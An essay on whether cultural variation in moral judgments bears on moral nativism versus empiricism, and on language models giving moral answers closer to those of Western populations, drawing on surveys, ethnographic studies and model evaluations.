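# Moral variation across cultures and the Western skew of language models' moral judgments

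## The two questions and the terms they need

Societies differ in what they judge right and wrong, and philosophers and psychologists have long disputed what those differences show. Some think people learn their morality from their community, while others think people are born with an outline of morality that each community fills in. More recently, researchers have put moral questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and found that the models' answers are closer to those of people in Western countries than to those of most of the world.

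People's moral judgments can differ greatly. For *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026), Pew Research Center asked more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviors was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. In Nigeria, 96% called homosexuality unacceptable, as did 93% in Indonesia, compared with 5% in both Germany and Sweden. In India, 65% called divorce unacceptable, compared with 4% in Sweden. People disagreed much less about extramarital affairs, which at least half of adults in every country called unacceptable.

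Pew did not survey China, but the World Values Survey, which is repeated in many countries, did. Its respondents rate a list of acts, including homosexuality, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the same question to language models from American and Chinese companies and compared the answers with those of people in both countries. Relative to the other acts, Americans rated homosexuality as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and the models' ratings were closer to the Americans'. If anything, the Chinese-made models rated it slightly higher than the American-made ones.

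This raises two questions. The first is whether the variation among societies favors the view that morality is learned over the view that some of its content is innate. The second is whether the models lean Western because of the particular text and human ratings that companies happened to train them on, or whether any learner of this kind would end up with the same lean. The two answers to the second question are partly compatible, because a program that learns from people's writing may be bound to pick up someone's morality, but whose depends on the writing it learns from.

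Both questions are about morality in the descriptive sense, which is what people consider good or bad and how that affects their lives. *Morality* (Barrett, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes this from the normative sense, which is what actually is good or bad. Answering the two questions therefore doesn't require deciding whether Nigerians or Swedes are right.

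### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

A moral norm is a community's shared rule about what is right, wrong or required, and breaking it draws disapproval. The community need not be a country, and a national average can hide several communities with different norms. In a Pew Research Center survey, 39% of adults in the United States said homosexuality is morally wrong, but the share was 59% among Protestants and 34% among Catholics.

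This definition is deliberately broad. Barrett points out that communities often moralize rules that could easily have been different. For example, some people consider it a duty to wear clothing that shows their religion, while others in the same country think such displays do social harm. Some theories reserve the word "moral" for universal principles of right and wrong and treat rules about dress or ritual as mere convention, but the boundary between the two is still an open problem. A narrow definition would also bias the answer to the question about people before anyone had looked at the evidence, because it would exclude many of the norms that vary most.

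Moral nativism is the view that people have innate structure specific to morality, such as principles, foundations or a moral faculty. Moral empiricism is the view that people acquire moral norms through general learning and emotion, with no innate moral content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* gives extreme twentieth-century examples of both views. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought the right rewards and punishments could lead people to judge virtually anything right or wrong. The biologist E. O. Wilson thought evolutionary biology could explain nearly all of human morality. Most researchers now favor some mixture of biology and culture.

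The dispute between nativists and empiricists is therefore narrower than the labels suggest. Serious nativists accept that a Swedish child has to learn Swedish views on divorce. Even a child who learned norms from experience alone would need memory, attention, the capacity to feel fear and affection, and some way of generalizing from one case to the next, so empiricists accept some innate equipment too. The two sides disagree about whether any of that equipment is specific to morality.

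A "domain-general" learning mechanism serves many subjects and is not built for morality in particular. A child who notices which acts make adults angry, and expects anger at similar acts, may be using the same ability she used to learn which dogs bite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reasoning puzzle that has been used to support the contrary idea. People make predictable mistakes when they check whether something violates an abstract rule linking numbers and colors, but they make fewer when the rule forbids drinking under a certain age. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby concluded that evolution had equipped people with a special capacity for catching violations of social rules. An empiricist would ask how much of the difference comes from practice, since everyone has spent years applying social rules and almost no time applying rules about numbers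 and colors.

Two nativist theories are especially relevant here because both account for cultural differences. Moral grammar theory is modeled on Noam Chomsky's account of language. In that account, children have an innate capacity for grammar that limits what a human grammar can be, and each language has one of the grammars those limits allow. Moral grammarians say the same of moralities. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt made influential, holds that people have a few innate sensitivities (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and that each culture develops them differently. Both theories predict that Nigerians and Swedes will disagree about many moral questions, so survey percentages alone cannot refute either one.

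### WEIRD populations

Until recently, most of the evidence about human moral judgment came from a small part of humanity. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called this group WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They argued that psychologists mostly study WEIRD people and that these people are unusual.

A count of research subjects in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007 found that 96% came from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. Many were undergraduates taking psychology courses. Psychologists had joked about this for decades. *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* (Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs, 2023) quotes a 1960s researcher who called the male college student the "white rat" of human experimentation.

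A narrow sample does little damage if people everywhere respond alike, or if the people in it are typical. Henrich and colleagues therefore reviewed experiments that researchers had run in more than one population, and arranged them in four comparisons, each inside the last:

- industrialized societies against small-scale ones, such as foragers and subsistence farmers
- Western industrialized societies against non-Western ones
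- Americans against other Westerners
- university-educated Americans, or students, against other Americans

They left out surveys of personal values, where everyone already expected differences, and covered only what researchers had assumed to be much the same in everyone. At each step they found cases in which the people psychologists usually study were at or near the end of the range.

In the Ultimatum Game, for example, an experimenter gives one player a sum of money. That player offers a share to an anonymous second player, who can accept it or reject it and leave both with nothing. Students in industrialized countries typically offer 40 to 50%, and often reject offers below about 30%. Some theorists had read this as evidence of an evolved human taste for fairness. When researchers took such games to 23 small-scale societies, people in some of the smallest made low offers and did not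 reject low offers from others. Henrich and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that the theorists had been Tsimane, forager-farmers of the Bolivian Amazon, with data only from Tsimane villages. They would have built a different theory of human nature that fitted their data well.

How much the games reveal about fairness is open to dispute. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, replied that players in different places may interpret the games differently, so the varied results need not reflect deep psychological differences. Their objection is a good reason for caution about the games, but it doesn't affect the figures on who takes part in research.

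The example most relevant to morality is Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which dominated the field in the 1970s and 1980s. Kohlberg presented boys and young men with moral dilemmas and studied the reasons they gave. He concluded that people progress through three levels. They first judge acts by their physical consequences, such as pain or pleasure, then by the standards of their group, and some eventually judge by abstract principles of justice and individual rights. A later review of studies from 27 countries found reasoning at the highest level in every Western urban sample and in no small-scale society. Schooling does not seem to explain the gap, since professors at Kuwait University scored lower than Western adults usually do.

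Henrich and colleagues point out that the highest level of the measure matches the moral code of most Western constitutions, so the results need not mean that most of the world is morally immature. People elsewhere, and religious conservatives in the West, also appeal to the duties that come with a person's role in the community and to the sanctity of the body, which college-educated Americans hardly do. A psychologist who treats the moral outlook of these Americans as the endpoint of human development will see duty and sanctity as earlier stages.

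The three psychologists take no position on what causes these differences. They mention social learning, direct responses to the environment, and genes as possibilities, so the differences should not be counted as evidence for empiricism. They also expect that a full inventory would reveal many similarities. For instance, in one set of experiments with students from many industrialized societies, willingness to punish people who contributed too little to a common fund did not differ among populations after the researchers controlled for age, sex and similar factors.

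The WEIRD label is rough. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), a study of language models, scores countries on each of the five letters separately and adds up the results. Japan and South Korea score high, although neither is Western. High-scoring countries also differ in their moral views. Pew Research Center found that 56% of South Koreans call homosexuality unacceptable, against 21% of Japanese, 39% of Americans and 5% of Swedes. For language models, "WEIRD skew" means that a model's moral answers are closer to those of WEIRD populations than to those of others. A model can therefore have the skew without matching any population well.

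### How a language model comes to give a moral answer

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. A program splits a very large body of writing into pieces, roughly words and parts of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. Over the whole body of text, this lowers the average of −log *p*(next piece | preceding pieces). The model will predict the end of an advice column or a sermon better if it has picked up what such writers condemn, even if nobody gives it a moral rule.

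A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. It continues text in whatever voice the text suggests. If a prompt opens like a letter to a village priest, the continuation will tend to read like the rest of that letter.

In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on example dialogues and on ratings of which replies people prefer. This turns a program that continues any document into an assistant that answers users in a fairly consistent voice. Haslett and colleagues note that developers commonly aim to make the assistant helpful, honest and harmless. People may disagree about what counts as harm. Both stages could tilt a model's moral answers. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the web is in English, and the raters and written guidelines used in post-training also reflect particular cultures.

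What one asks the finished model also matters. Its default answer is its reply when the prompt names no society or role, as in "Is divorce justifiable?" Its society-conditioned estimate is its reply when asked how people in a named society would judge, as in "How would people in Egypt answer that question?" A model may predict Egyptian answers accurately while its default answer stays close to Swedish ones, just as a Swedish anthropologist may know Egyptian opinion on divorce very well without sharing it. Someone who looks only at default answers could then mistake the skew for ignorance of other societies.

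Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the difference on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They scored the distance between a model's answers and those of people in a given country from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the average distance was 0.343 when the prompt named no country. It fell to 0.313 when they asked the model to answer as though it were a person from that country, and to 0.270 when they asked it to predict how such a person would answer. Role-play and prediction are therefore not interchangeable either, and most of the original distance remained even with the prediction prompt.

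Default answers have weaknesses as data. When the prompt gave no nationality, five of the twenty models that Haslett and colleagues tested always refused to answer some World Values Survey items, such as the one on abortion. Default answers also depend on the prompt's wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that changing only the tone of the instructions can move a model's place on a chart of national values by as much as the distance between countries.

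### Why the two questions meet

The dispute between nativists and empiricists has lasted partly because nobody can run the experiment that would show how much of a child's morality comes from experience. Researchers would need a full record of what the child saw and heard, which is impractical, and a second child, alike in other respects but raised on different experiences, which would be unethical. With a language model, both are possible in principle. Researchers can read the training text, remove part of it, retrain from scratch, and put the same moral questions to both models. They can also question a base model before and after post-training to see which stage changed its answers.

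This is why the question about models bears on the question about people. If a program with no built-in moral rules learns a community's norms from text and applies them sensibly to new cases, then general learning can do at least that much. If its norms change when the text changes, the program behaves somewhat as empiricists say children do.

The experiment is currently hard to run on the best-known systems. Haslett and colleagues complain that even companies that present their models as open, such as Meta and DeepSeek, keep their training data private, so outsiders can only speculate about causes. Researchers who want to control what a model learns from generally have to train a smaller model themselves or retrain one whose weights are public.

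A model is also a strange stand-in for a child. It has no body or family, and it is trained on far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime. People wrote nearly all of that text, and most of them were adults who already had moral views. If nativists are right, innate moral capacities shaped what those people wrote, and a model could learn the resulting patterns without having such capacities itself.

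## What moral variation can and cannot show about innateness

Nativists and empiricists both expect societies to disagree about matters such as divorce. Such disagreement supports one view over the other only to the extent that that view makes it more likely, which depends on what "innate" means.

In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz calls a psychological trait innate if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to it, and he uses animals to show how different such traits can be. Some are rigid, like much insect behavior. Others have a few possible forms: when the male leader of a harem of blue-headed wrasse dies, the largest female turns into a male. Still others are open-ended. A starling can imitate the songs of many other birds, using an ability that evolved for learning songs. If morality were rigid, every society would have the same rules. If it worked like the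 wrasse, there would be a fixed number of variants. If it worked like starling song, there could be any number of variants, and the evidence for innateness would be that general learning couldn't explain how children pick them up.

Prinz thinks morality is more like two animal tricks. Skinner used rewards to train pigeons to play toy pianos, which they learned through general learning, without any innate gift for music. Flea circuses get fleas to play catch by coating a ball in a chemical that fleas dislike, so that each flea knocks it away toward the next. This trick puts an old reflex to a new use. Prinz suspects that general learning and old responses put to new uses are together enough to explain morality.

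### Prinz's case against innate morality

According to Prinz, a nativist who argues from a universal rule has to show that every society has the rule, that only innateness plausibly explains it, and that the innate machinery behind it is specific to morality. He examines the most likely candidates and finds that each fails at least one of these requirements.

A rule against harming people is a promising candidate for an innate moral rule, but societies have allowed harm for punishment, conquest, beauty and fun. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from the next village, and women cheered when he came home. Adding "unless there is an overriding reason" makes the rule universal, but if each society supplies its own reasons, the rule no longer forbids any particular harm. "Avoid whistling unless there is an overriding reason to whistle"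 is just as universal. Most societies do forbid some violence, but an innate rule isn't needed to explain this, since a group without such rules would have trouble holding together, and people who are fond of one another don't want each other hurt.

Sharing is nearly universal too, but the amounts differ. In the Ultimatum Game, the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% of the money on average, well below the usual Western offer, and their most common offer was 15%. Prinz links these differences to how people make a living. The Machiguenga work small family plots and depend little on outsiders, while people who trade heavily or hunt very large game need to cooperate beyond the family and tend to split the money more evenly.

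Incest is the hardest case for Prinz, because inbreeding spreads harmful recessive traits and natural selection would favor people who avoided it. An innate taboo can't extend to cousins, since an estimated 20% of the world's couples are married to cousins. But nearly everyone avoids sex with parents and siblings, and Prinz accepts that this avoidance may be innate, though he denies that the moral rule against it is. People also avoid moldy bread, but they don't feel ashamed if they eat some by accident or condemn others who do. A society has to make an extra effort to turn avoidance into a taboo, and he cites a large cross-cultural sample in which only 44% of cultures had a taboo on incest within the immediate family. That figure may be too low, since an ethnographer could easily fail to record a rule that nobody needs to state.

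Prinz's own account starts from emotions that aren't moral. If parents respond to hitting with anger or by withdrawing affection, the child comes to feel bad about hitting, which is the beginning of guilt. People also have emotions about emotions, as when someone feels guilty for not feeling sorry. And because they can imagine being in another person's position, they get angry on behalf of strangers. Every society develops a morality because adults everywhere punish children and need rules for living together, but moralities differ because adults punish different things. He compares morality to religion, which is also found everywhere and which, he says, most researchers regard as a byproduct of other capacities.

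This removes support from nativism without refuting it, and Prinz acknowledges that he has not shown that there are no innate moral rules. His argument also depends heavily on his definition of a moral attitude, which requires a readiness to feel guilt or shame for doing something oneself and to blame others who do it. He grants that people may have innate tendencies to reciprocate and to avoid incest. A nativist who used the word "moral" more broadly could accept nearly all of his facts and call those tendencies innate morality, so more examples of unusual customs wouldn't settle the disagreement.

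### Moral grammar and the poverty of the moral stimulus

Moral grammarians look for something deeper than the rules that Prinz examines. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested comparing moral judgment with the sense of grammar. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail developed the comparison, and so did the psychologist Marc Hauser (2008) in his two lectures, *The Seeds of Humanity*.

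Their favorite examples involve a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it permissible to flip a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most also think it wrong to push a heavy man into the trolley's path, although this would also kill one person to save five. One proposed principle is that harm used as a means to a good end is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Hauser reports that people from many cultures judge in line with this principle, but that few mention it when explaining their judgments. He concedes that no principle proposed so far, including this one, fits all the trolley cases that philosophers have invented.

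If nobody can state the principle, it is hard to see how anyone could have taught it. This is the intuition behind the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, which Dwyer, Mikhail and Hauser adapted from Chomsky's work on grammar:

1. Children of a certain age follow a certain rule or draw a certain distinction.
2. Their experience fits many other rules equally well, so general learning could not have singled this one out.
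3. Something innate and specific to the subject must therefore have narrowed the choice.

Dwyer applied the argument to the distinction between moral rules, such as not hitting classmates, and conventions, such as not wearing pajamas to school. Children begin to draw this distinction between the ages of two and three. Parents differ greatly in how they raise children, punish breaches of both kinds of rule, and don't explain the distinction, yet children all over the world seem to arrive at it.

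Prinz replies that children's experience is richer than that. Parents tend to handle the two kinds of breach differently, and other children get angry at a classmate who starts fights but only laugh at one who wears pajamas to school. Nielsen (2013), in *It's Complicated*, argues more generally that nativists overlook much of what children's social and cultural surroundings offer them. Dwyer could answer that no child has met every wrong, since a child punished by her parents for bullying has no experience of embezzlement or axe murder. Prinz thinks she can work out most of the rest from "don't hurt people", and he predicts that children will do badly where generalizing is harder, as with rules about sex and rank.

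One anecdote also seems to show morality without any teaching. In 1799 a boy of about twelve came out of a French forest where he had apparently grown up alone. A young physician named Itard took charge of him and decided to test his sense of justice. After the boy had done well in a lesson, Itard scattered his books and dragged him toward a closet where he had previously been locked up. The boy, who usually submitted to punishment, fought back and bit him. Itard was delighted, but Prinz finds the episode less convincing, because Itard had already spent a long time punishing the boy for stealing, and because even rats can react violently when punishment replaces an expected reward.

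So the argument depends on its second premise, and Hauser himself says that very little is known about the moral input children receive. Until someone measures that input, neither side can say whether it is sparse. Both sides would also need to know how much an efficient general learner could learn from it, which is a question for models of learning.

Moral grammarians borrow Chomsky's idea of parameters to explain why moralities differ. Parameters are the few choices that the shared principles of grammar leave open, such as whether prepositions come before or after the noun. The speech a child hears determines which option they learn. Hauser thinks experience likewise selects among moral options that biology supplies.

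Hauser and Linda Abarbanell tested people in a rural Mayan population. They translated moral dilemmas into Tseltal and back, and replaced the usual scale with one running from "very bad" to "very good", because Tseltal has no words for "forbidden" and "permissible". Like Western internet users, the Mayans judged harm used as a means worse than harm caused as a side effect. Unlike the Western users, they judged allowing a harm as harshly as causing it, and a second group of Mayans did the same with new dilemmas. They still held a person who acted more responsible for causing the harm than one who let it happen. Hauser suggests that the distinction between means and side effects may be a universal principle and the distinction between acts and omissions an optional parameter.

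The result is as consistent with learning as it is with parameters. Mayans who lived in a city and had more schooling did judge acts worse than omissions, and Hauser mentions education and the anonymity of city life as possible reasons. The finding also surprised the researchers, so they had not used the theory to predict which distinction would vary. Another reason for caution is that Harvard University later found Hauser solely responsible for eight counts of scientific misconduct. Nielsen, who mentions the misconduct finding, knew of no problematic experiment that affected his own discussion of moral nativism, and other researchers hold the same general position.

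### Moral foundations theory

In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) propose that people have an innate readiness to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at certain kinds of events. They compare this readiness to the way people acquire fears. People are born with few fears but easily learn to fear snakes or spiders. It is much harder to make someone afraid of flowers, or even of knives and fire, because evolution did not prepare people to learn those fears.

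To find moral equivalents, they counted the kinds of situation that came up in five works by social scientists on moral universals, cultural differences and other primates. Suffering, hierarchy and reciprocity appeared in all five. They added purity on the basis of research into rules about food, sex and corpses. Each sensitivity now has a wider set of triggers than it originally did. They argue that compassion evolved because it made mothers respond to their own children's distress, but that baby seals now trigger it too. Communities build virtues on these reactions, and one community may prize obedience while another hardly mentions it.

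"Innate" here means organized in advance of experience, though experience can revise that organization. Later statements of the theory describe a first draft of the moral mind that people edit as they grow up in a culture. Haidt and Joseph give the example of American college students who feel a flash of disgust at a story about someone eating their dead pet dog. The students struggle to justify the reaction because their culture no longer supports a morality of purity.

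Prinz accepts that such domains may be universal but asks whether they are moral to begin with. People naturally feel disgust at rotting meat and bodily fluids. A community that wants to condemn some sexual act can point out its resemblance to these things and teach children to be ashamed of it. This teaching creates a morality of purity from an emotion that evolved for something else. Both accounts treat disgust as innate and particular purity rules as local, but they differ over whether people also have some innate readiness to apply disgust to conduct.

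Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected in 2011 that moral foundations theory left "innate" and "module" (its term for a fast, specialized mental process) unclear, and that both the number of foundations and the way they divided up morality looked contrived. The list has changed over time, with loyalty moving from a virtue under hierarchy in 2004 to a foundation of its own in later versions. Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory* starts from the idea that morality is a collection of biological and cultural traits that promote cooperation, and someone who starts there would have no particular reason to arrive at the same list.

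Haidt and Joseph (2011) replied in *How Moral Foundations Theory Succeeded in Building on Sand*. As the title suggests, they claimed that the theory had succeeded without claiming that it had firm ground. This is a reasonable defense of a scheme for sorting moral concerns, which can be useful before anyone finds the genes or brain circuits behind it. It is a weaker defense of the claim about innateness. If experience can edit an innate first draft in any way, the draft is compatible with any finished morality, so a nativist has to say what the editing can't do. Haidt and Joseph had suggested some limits in 2004, when they doubted that upbringing could instill just any virtue. Their examples of virtues that would be hard to instill were loving all people equally and deferring to those who are smaller, younger or weaker than oneself.

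### An innate capacity to learn norms, or a learned one

The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich propose that people have an innate mechanism for learning and following norms, but no innate moral content. One part of the mechanism infers the community's norms from other people's behavior and stores them. Another part makes people want to follow those norms for their own sake and punish those who break them. Because the norms themselves are learned from the community, a child could acquire one about head-hunting, cousin marriage or shoes in the same way. This is the same kind of innateness as the starling's, and it would explain why norms and punishment are found everywhere while the norms themselves vary so much. Whether the theory counts as moral nativism depends on whether a mechanism for norms in general is specific enough to morality.

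An empiricist will ask for evidence that the machinery is specialized. Cosmides and Tooby's reasoning puzzle about numbers, colors and drinking ages may not provide it because, as Prinz points out, the two versions involve different tasks. In the abstract version people check whether a generalization is true, while in the social version they take a rule for granted and look for people who violate it. People also do well when the rule is merely prudent, such as "If you keep your guns in the house, then unload them," which suggests a general ability to reason about rules.

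Even if people everywhere had a special mechanism for norms, they might have learned it. In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) distinguishes what people inherit through genes, what they learn from their own experience, and what they learn from others. For example, West African children learn from adults how to ferment bitter manioc, a starchy root, so that it is safe to eat. A child who relied on trial and error would almost certainly die of cyanide poisoning first. Heyes has argued that people acquire even imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds partly by learning from others. She calls these abilities "cognitive gadgets", which people assemble from older, genetically inherited parts. A mechanism for learning norms could be a gadget too, but Heyes reported that she still couldn't tell after about a year of reading in moral psychology, and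 she allows that morality may have no dedicated mechanisms.

Heyes also explains why one can't equate what varies with what people learn from one another. Every society might teach the same lesson, so there would be no variation. Two groups might also differ for other reasons, for example because they live in different surroundings and the members of each group independently work out the same response to their own.

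### How much the variation counts for

A ratio makes the inference explicit:

P(variation | empiricism) / P(variation | nativism)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that societies' moralities would differ if empiricism were true, divided by the probability that they would differ if nativism were true. The odds one gives to empiricism after seeing the differences should equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is close to 1, even striking differences hardly change the odds.

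Suppose people have an innate moral grammar with ten parameters, each with two settings. That allows 2^10 = 1,024 moralities. If societies settle each parameter independently, and both settings are equally common, two societies will have different moralities with probability 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. Even if empiricism made a difference certain, finding one would favor empiricism over the innate grammar by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001. Someone who began at 50% confidence in empiricism should move to at most about 50.02%.

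The assumption that both settings are equally common hardly matters. If 90% of societies shared the more popular setting on each parameter, two societies would still differ on at least one parameter about 86% of the time. The chance that twenty societies would all match on every parameter would be less than one in a billion.

The same evidence is much stronger against rigid nativism, the view that everyone has an innate rule that experience can hardly change. If this view gave only a 5% chance of finding any society without the rule, and empiricism made finding one almost certain, then finding one would favor empiricism by a likelihood ratio of about 20 and raise its probability from 50% to about 95%. Prinz's examples are therefore strong evidence against fixed rules about harm or cousin marriage, but almost no evidence against moral grammar, moral foundations theory or Sripada and Stich's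 mechanism.

Universals are not much better evidence for nativism. As Prinz notes, most cultures have fire, clothing, weapons and marriage, and hardly anyone thinks those are innate. People with similar minds who face similar problems often find similar solutions, so empiricism predicts a fair amount of agreement too.

A closer description of moral variation could reveal more about innateness than the mere fact that moralities vary. A theory with ten two-way parameters allows at most 1,024 moralities. But Hauser says that researchers don't yet understand the range of possible moral systems, and nobody has fixed the number of parameters. With twenty, the limit rises to 1,048,576, far more than the number of societies that anyone could study. How moralities differ might be more informative than how many there are. Prinz observes that there are countless rules about suffering and countless ways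 to arrange a hierarchy, which doesn't look like the result of a few two-way parameters. If careful measurement found that moralities vary continuously, without clusters, that would be evidence against such parameters. It would be weaker evidence against moral foundations, which can be stronger or weaker in different places.

### Disagreements that are really about facts

Some differences that look moral may be differences in factual belief. Suppose people in one village punish anyone who fishes during a festival, because they believe it brings disease on everyone. People in the next village don't believe this, and they fish all year. Both villages may accept that it is wrong to endanger one's neighbors. They would then disagree only about what causes disease. A nativist can argue that many famous moral disagreements are of this kind and that the underlying principles are the same everywhere.

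The objection is sound in principle, and it helps a defender of rigid rules, for whom every apparent exception is a problem. It does much less to show that the shared principle is innate, because parents in both villages could have taught their children not to endanger the neighbors, and any village has reason to teach this.

The objection also cannot explain away every disagreement. Prinz mentions a study in which some people thought it morally wrong to wash a toilet with the national flag. It is hard to think of a fact about flags or toilets that would settle their disagreement with people who don't mind. Factual beliefs can also follow from moral ones. Haidt and Joseph argue that people usually reach a verdict within a second or two and then look for reasons, so a villager who already disapproves of fishing at the festival may be more willing to believe that it spreads disease.

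A theorist who can freely attribute hidden beliefs to people can explain away any moral disagreement. For example, some psychologists hold that moral rules are always about harm, a view that has trouble explaining Jewish dietary laws. Prinz says these psychologists could reply that Jews imagine violations harm God, or that Jews regard the laws as mere convention, but he calls both replies ad hoc. A better approach is to ask people what they believe about the facts, and then whether they would still think the act wrong if those beliefs were false.

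### Evidence that could tell the views apart

If innate structure limits morality, some moralities should be absent from every society, even where nothing practical prevents them. Two norms might also each be common but never occur together. Hauser allows that children may be unable to learn a missing morality, or that they may learn it and their society may then fall apart. Only an inability to learn it would support nativism, because empiricists also expect that no lasting society will require parents to kill all their infants. Other moralities may be missing only because nobody has tried them. Hauser therefore wants researchers to go beyond cataloging cultures and run experiments on which norms people find intelligible, acceptable and learnable.

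In such experiments, researchers could invent norms, match them for complexity and number of examples, and measure how fast people learn them. Haidt and Joseph point out that animals can learn some associations in a single trial and fail to learn others in thousands. If morality works like that, people should learn to defer to the strong much more easily than to defer to the weak. But adults have years of practice with their own society's norms, so the experiment would need young learners or learners from very different societies. It would also need to present the same norms as practical advice or as rules in a game. If the same ones were still easier to learn, a general emotion or habit of thought could explain the advantage. If the advantage appeared only when people were learning what to blame others for, a mechanism dedicated to morality would be more likely.

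Hauser suggests studying children who move to another culture at different ages, for example through adoption, to see whether learning a second morality differs from learning the first. He knew of no study that had looked for a critical period in moral development like the one researchers have proposed for language.

How easily experience can reverse a response also bears on whether the response is innate. Many psychologists regard emotional contagion, the immediate and involuntary sharing of someone else's feelings, as innate. Heyes describes an experiment in which people playing a game saw another person grimace while they were smiling, or the reverse. After only 16 such occasions, they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile and smile at a grimace. This result is hard to reconcile with a rigid innate response and fits better with a first draft, which is supposed to be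 open to revision.

The age at which children first draw a moral distinction is informative about innateness only alongside a record of what they have experienced. Nativists often cite studies of infants, but Heyes considers it a mistake to rely on early appearance alone, because infants learn a great deal very quickly. It is evidence for nativism if children draw a distinction before meeting any relevant examples, and evidence for learning if they draw it earlier in homes where adults teach it more. Late appearance by itself is weak evidence of learning, since puberty comes late and is not learned.

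## Surveys and ethnographic records of moral norms

Researchers have compared moralities on a large scale by reading what anthropologists wrote about particular societies and by asking people in dozens of countries the same questions. Studies of the anthropological records have mostly reported agreement, while the surveys have mostly reported disagreement. Much of this contrast comes from differences in how specific the compared norms are.

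### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that moralities are sets of evolved and invented solutions to problems of cooperation. They took the problems from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others do. For example, two people who want the same field can fight over it, or leave it with whoever held it first and both avoid injury. The theory predicts that people everywhere will think it good to respect the first holder's claim, and also to help kin, help their group, return favors and injuries, be brave, defer to superiors and divide disputed resources.

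They drew their evidence from a digital archive of ethnographies, choosing 60 societies from six regions of the world. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived in each one for more than a year. A search for material on ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the authors read each paragraph and recorded whether it described any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

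The third coder agreed with the authors on 87% of decisions. Most of these were easy decisions that a behavior was absent, so Cohen's kappa is more informative. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.58 overall and 0.75 for property, but only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, because the third coder had counted sharing of any kind. The three coders resolved all their differences through discussion.

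Of the 962 moral judgments in the final count, 961 were favorable. In the one exception, an ethnographer reported admiration among the Chuuk of Micronesia for people who steal openly, because doing so shows they aren't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

| Behavior | Favorable paragraphs | Unfavorable paragraphs | Societies with favorable evidence (of 60) |
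|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 (90%) |
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 (72%) |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 (15%) |

Sixty societies and seven behaviors make 420 combinations. The coders found evidence that the society approved of the behavior in 264 of them (63%), and no evidence either way in the rest. Sparse ethnographic records probably explain many of the gaps, since the coders found approval of more behaviors in societies with more text in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). They found approval of only two among the Tzeltal, the Mayan people whose moral judgments Hauser and Abarbanell tested, and it's hard to believe the Tzeltal have no view on the other five.

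The coding rules also made approval easier to find than indifference. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, while an ethnographer whose hosts didn't care about bravery might never have mentioned it. Curry and colleagues did not formally code for indifference, though they say they saw no cases and would have noticed any. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, lists other biases common in this kind of research, including systematically missing data, unrepresentative samples of societies and outdated coding categories.

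Alfano, Cheong and Curry later extended the search to 256 societies, using a computer to find words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people get their food. The computer's results matched the earlier hand-coding well enough for them to trust the method. However, the texts came from the same archive, so adding societies does not remove the ethnographers' biases.

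### Whether "help your kin" is a shared norm

A rule can be universal because it is vague. The instructions to the coders defined helping kin to include caring for a frail relative, leaving property to one's children and avenging a relative's death. Two societies could therefore both count as approving of helping kin even if one required a man to kill his brother's murderer and the other would hang him for it. Property raises the same problem, because Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own what, and some societies allowed people to own other people.

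The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the study, suggested that "cooperation" may be too broad a concept to determine which forms of it suit a particular society. Barrett raises a similar possibility about manners. Different rules about what to wear to a wedding or a funeral might all rest on "don't be rude," though that principle alone is not enough to work out what to wear.

Still, "help your kin" has content. It implies that a parent needs an excuse for neglecting a child but not for feeding one. A society that held the reverse would be a counterexample, and the coders looked for such societies and found none. This regularity counts against Locke, whom Curry and colleagues quote as saying that almost every moral principle is scorned by some society.

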